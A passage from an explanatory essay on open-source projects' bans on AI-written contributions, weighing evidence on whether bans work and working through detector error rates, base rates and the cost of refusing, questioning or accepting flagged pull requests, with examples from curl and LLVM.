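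Ma and colleagues also used a detector to assess whether the bans worked. Suspected AI answers fell sharply in communities with bans and rose slightly elsewhere. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because moderators were using detectors too. If they removed human answers that looked like AI, the measured amount of AI would also fall. The study covers little more than four months, and an accepted answer isn't necessarily correct. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier study, of communities dominated by the programming site Stack Overflow, which found that both questions and answers declined after a ban.

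In software, the closest study to a test of a ban is one on AI policies and disclosure by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. It linked the adoption of such policies to richer review discussions and differences in code quality, but the summary there doesn't isolate the effect of bans. Any study of bans could currently follow projects for only a short time, because most of the policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked are new.

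### How sure to be before refusing

Even an accurate detector doesn't determine how certain a project should be before it refuses a contribution. That depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a contribution breaks the rule. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive, and accepting it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a false negative. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

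*p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If wrongly refusing someone's own work is five times as bad as accepting a contribution that breaks the rule, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 1), or 0.83. The greater weight could reflect the lost code and the effect on the person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey of contributors whose pull requests weren't accepted, in which about 30% said the experience had discouraged them.

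The value of *p* depends on the base rate. With the detector imagined earlier, which catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 5% of human code, *p* for a flagged contribution reaches 0.83 only if AI wrote at least 22% of the contributions. If the first test showed that the detector wrongly flags 15% of newcomers' work, a flag on a newcomer's contribution would be right only 72% of the time even at a base rate of 30%, so it wouldn't justify refusal.

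The harm assigned to each error depends on why the project has the rule. If the project fears a copyright claim and rates the harm of a false negative at 20 instead of 1, the threshold for refusal falls to 0.2. If it cares only about quality, and the second test shows that origin adds nothing to the other evidence, there is little reason to think that accepting AI code does extra harm. The harm of a false negative is then close to zero, so almost no level of certainty would justify refusal.

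The formula also treats refusing work that really is AI-written as harmless, which may be wrong. Stenberg explains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the AI-assisted vulnerability reports curl receives are now typically accurate, if too wordy. If the project ignored a real flaw because AI found it, curl's users would remain exposed, even if the project was certain of the report's origin.

A project can also respond to a flag by asking for a test or an explanation. Suppose this costs 0.25 when the contributor wrote the code, for the time and annoyance. When AI wrote it, suppose asking reduces the cost from 1 to 0.4, because some contributors improve or withdraw their work. The expected costs at the three base rates used earlier are:

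| Base rate | Chance that a flag is correct | Accept without asking | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.55 |
| 30% | 89% | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

At a base rate of 30%, asking the contributor questions is the best option, followed by refusing, then accepting without asking. The option to ask raises the threshold for refusal from 0.83 to 0.92. The losses used in this calculation are invented, and asking would achieve less if contributors could easily pass every question to a chatbot. LLVM tries to prevent this by requiring contributors to answer reviewers' questions without consulting the AI, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026).

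Some of these milder responses don't need a detector. After a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, some of them from people who didn't seem to understand their own changes, curl cut the number of pull requests each person may have open at once to two. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 says that the limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI. A project could also ask every contributor for a test or an explanation. With the figures in the example, asking everyone would be better than asking nobody if AI wrote at least 29% of contributions.
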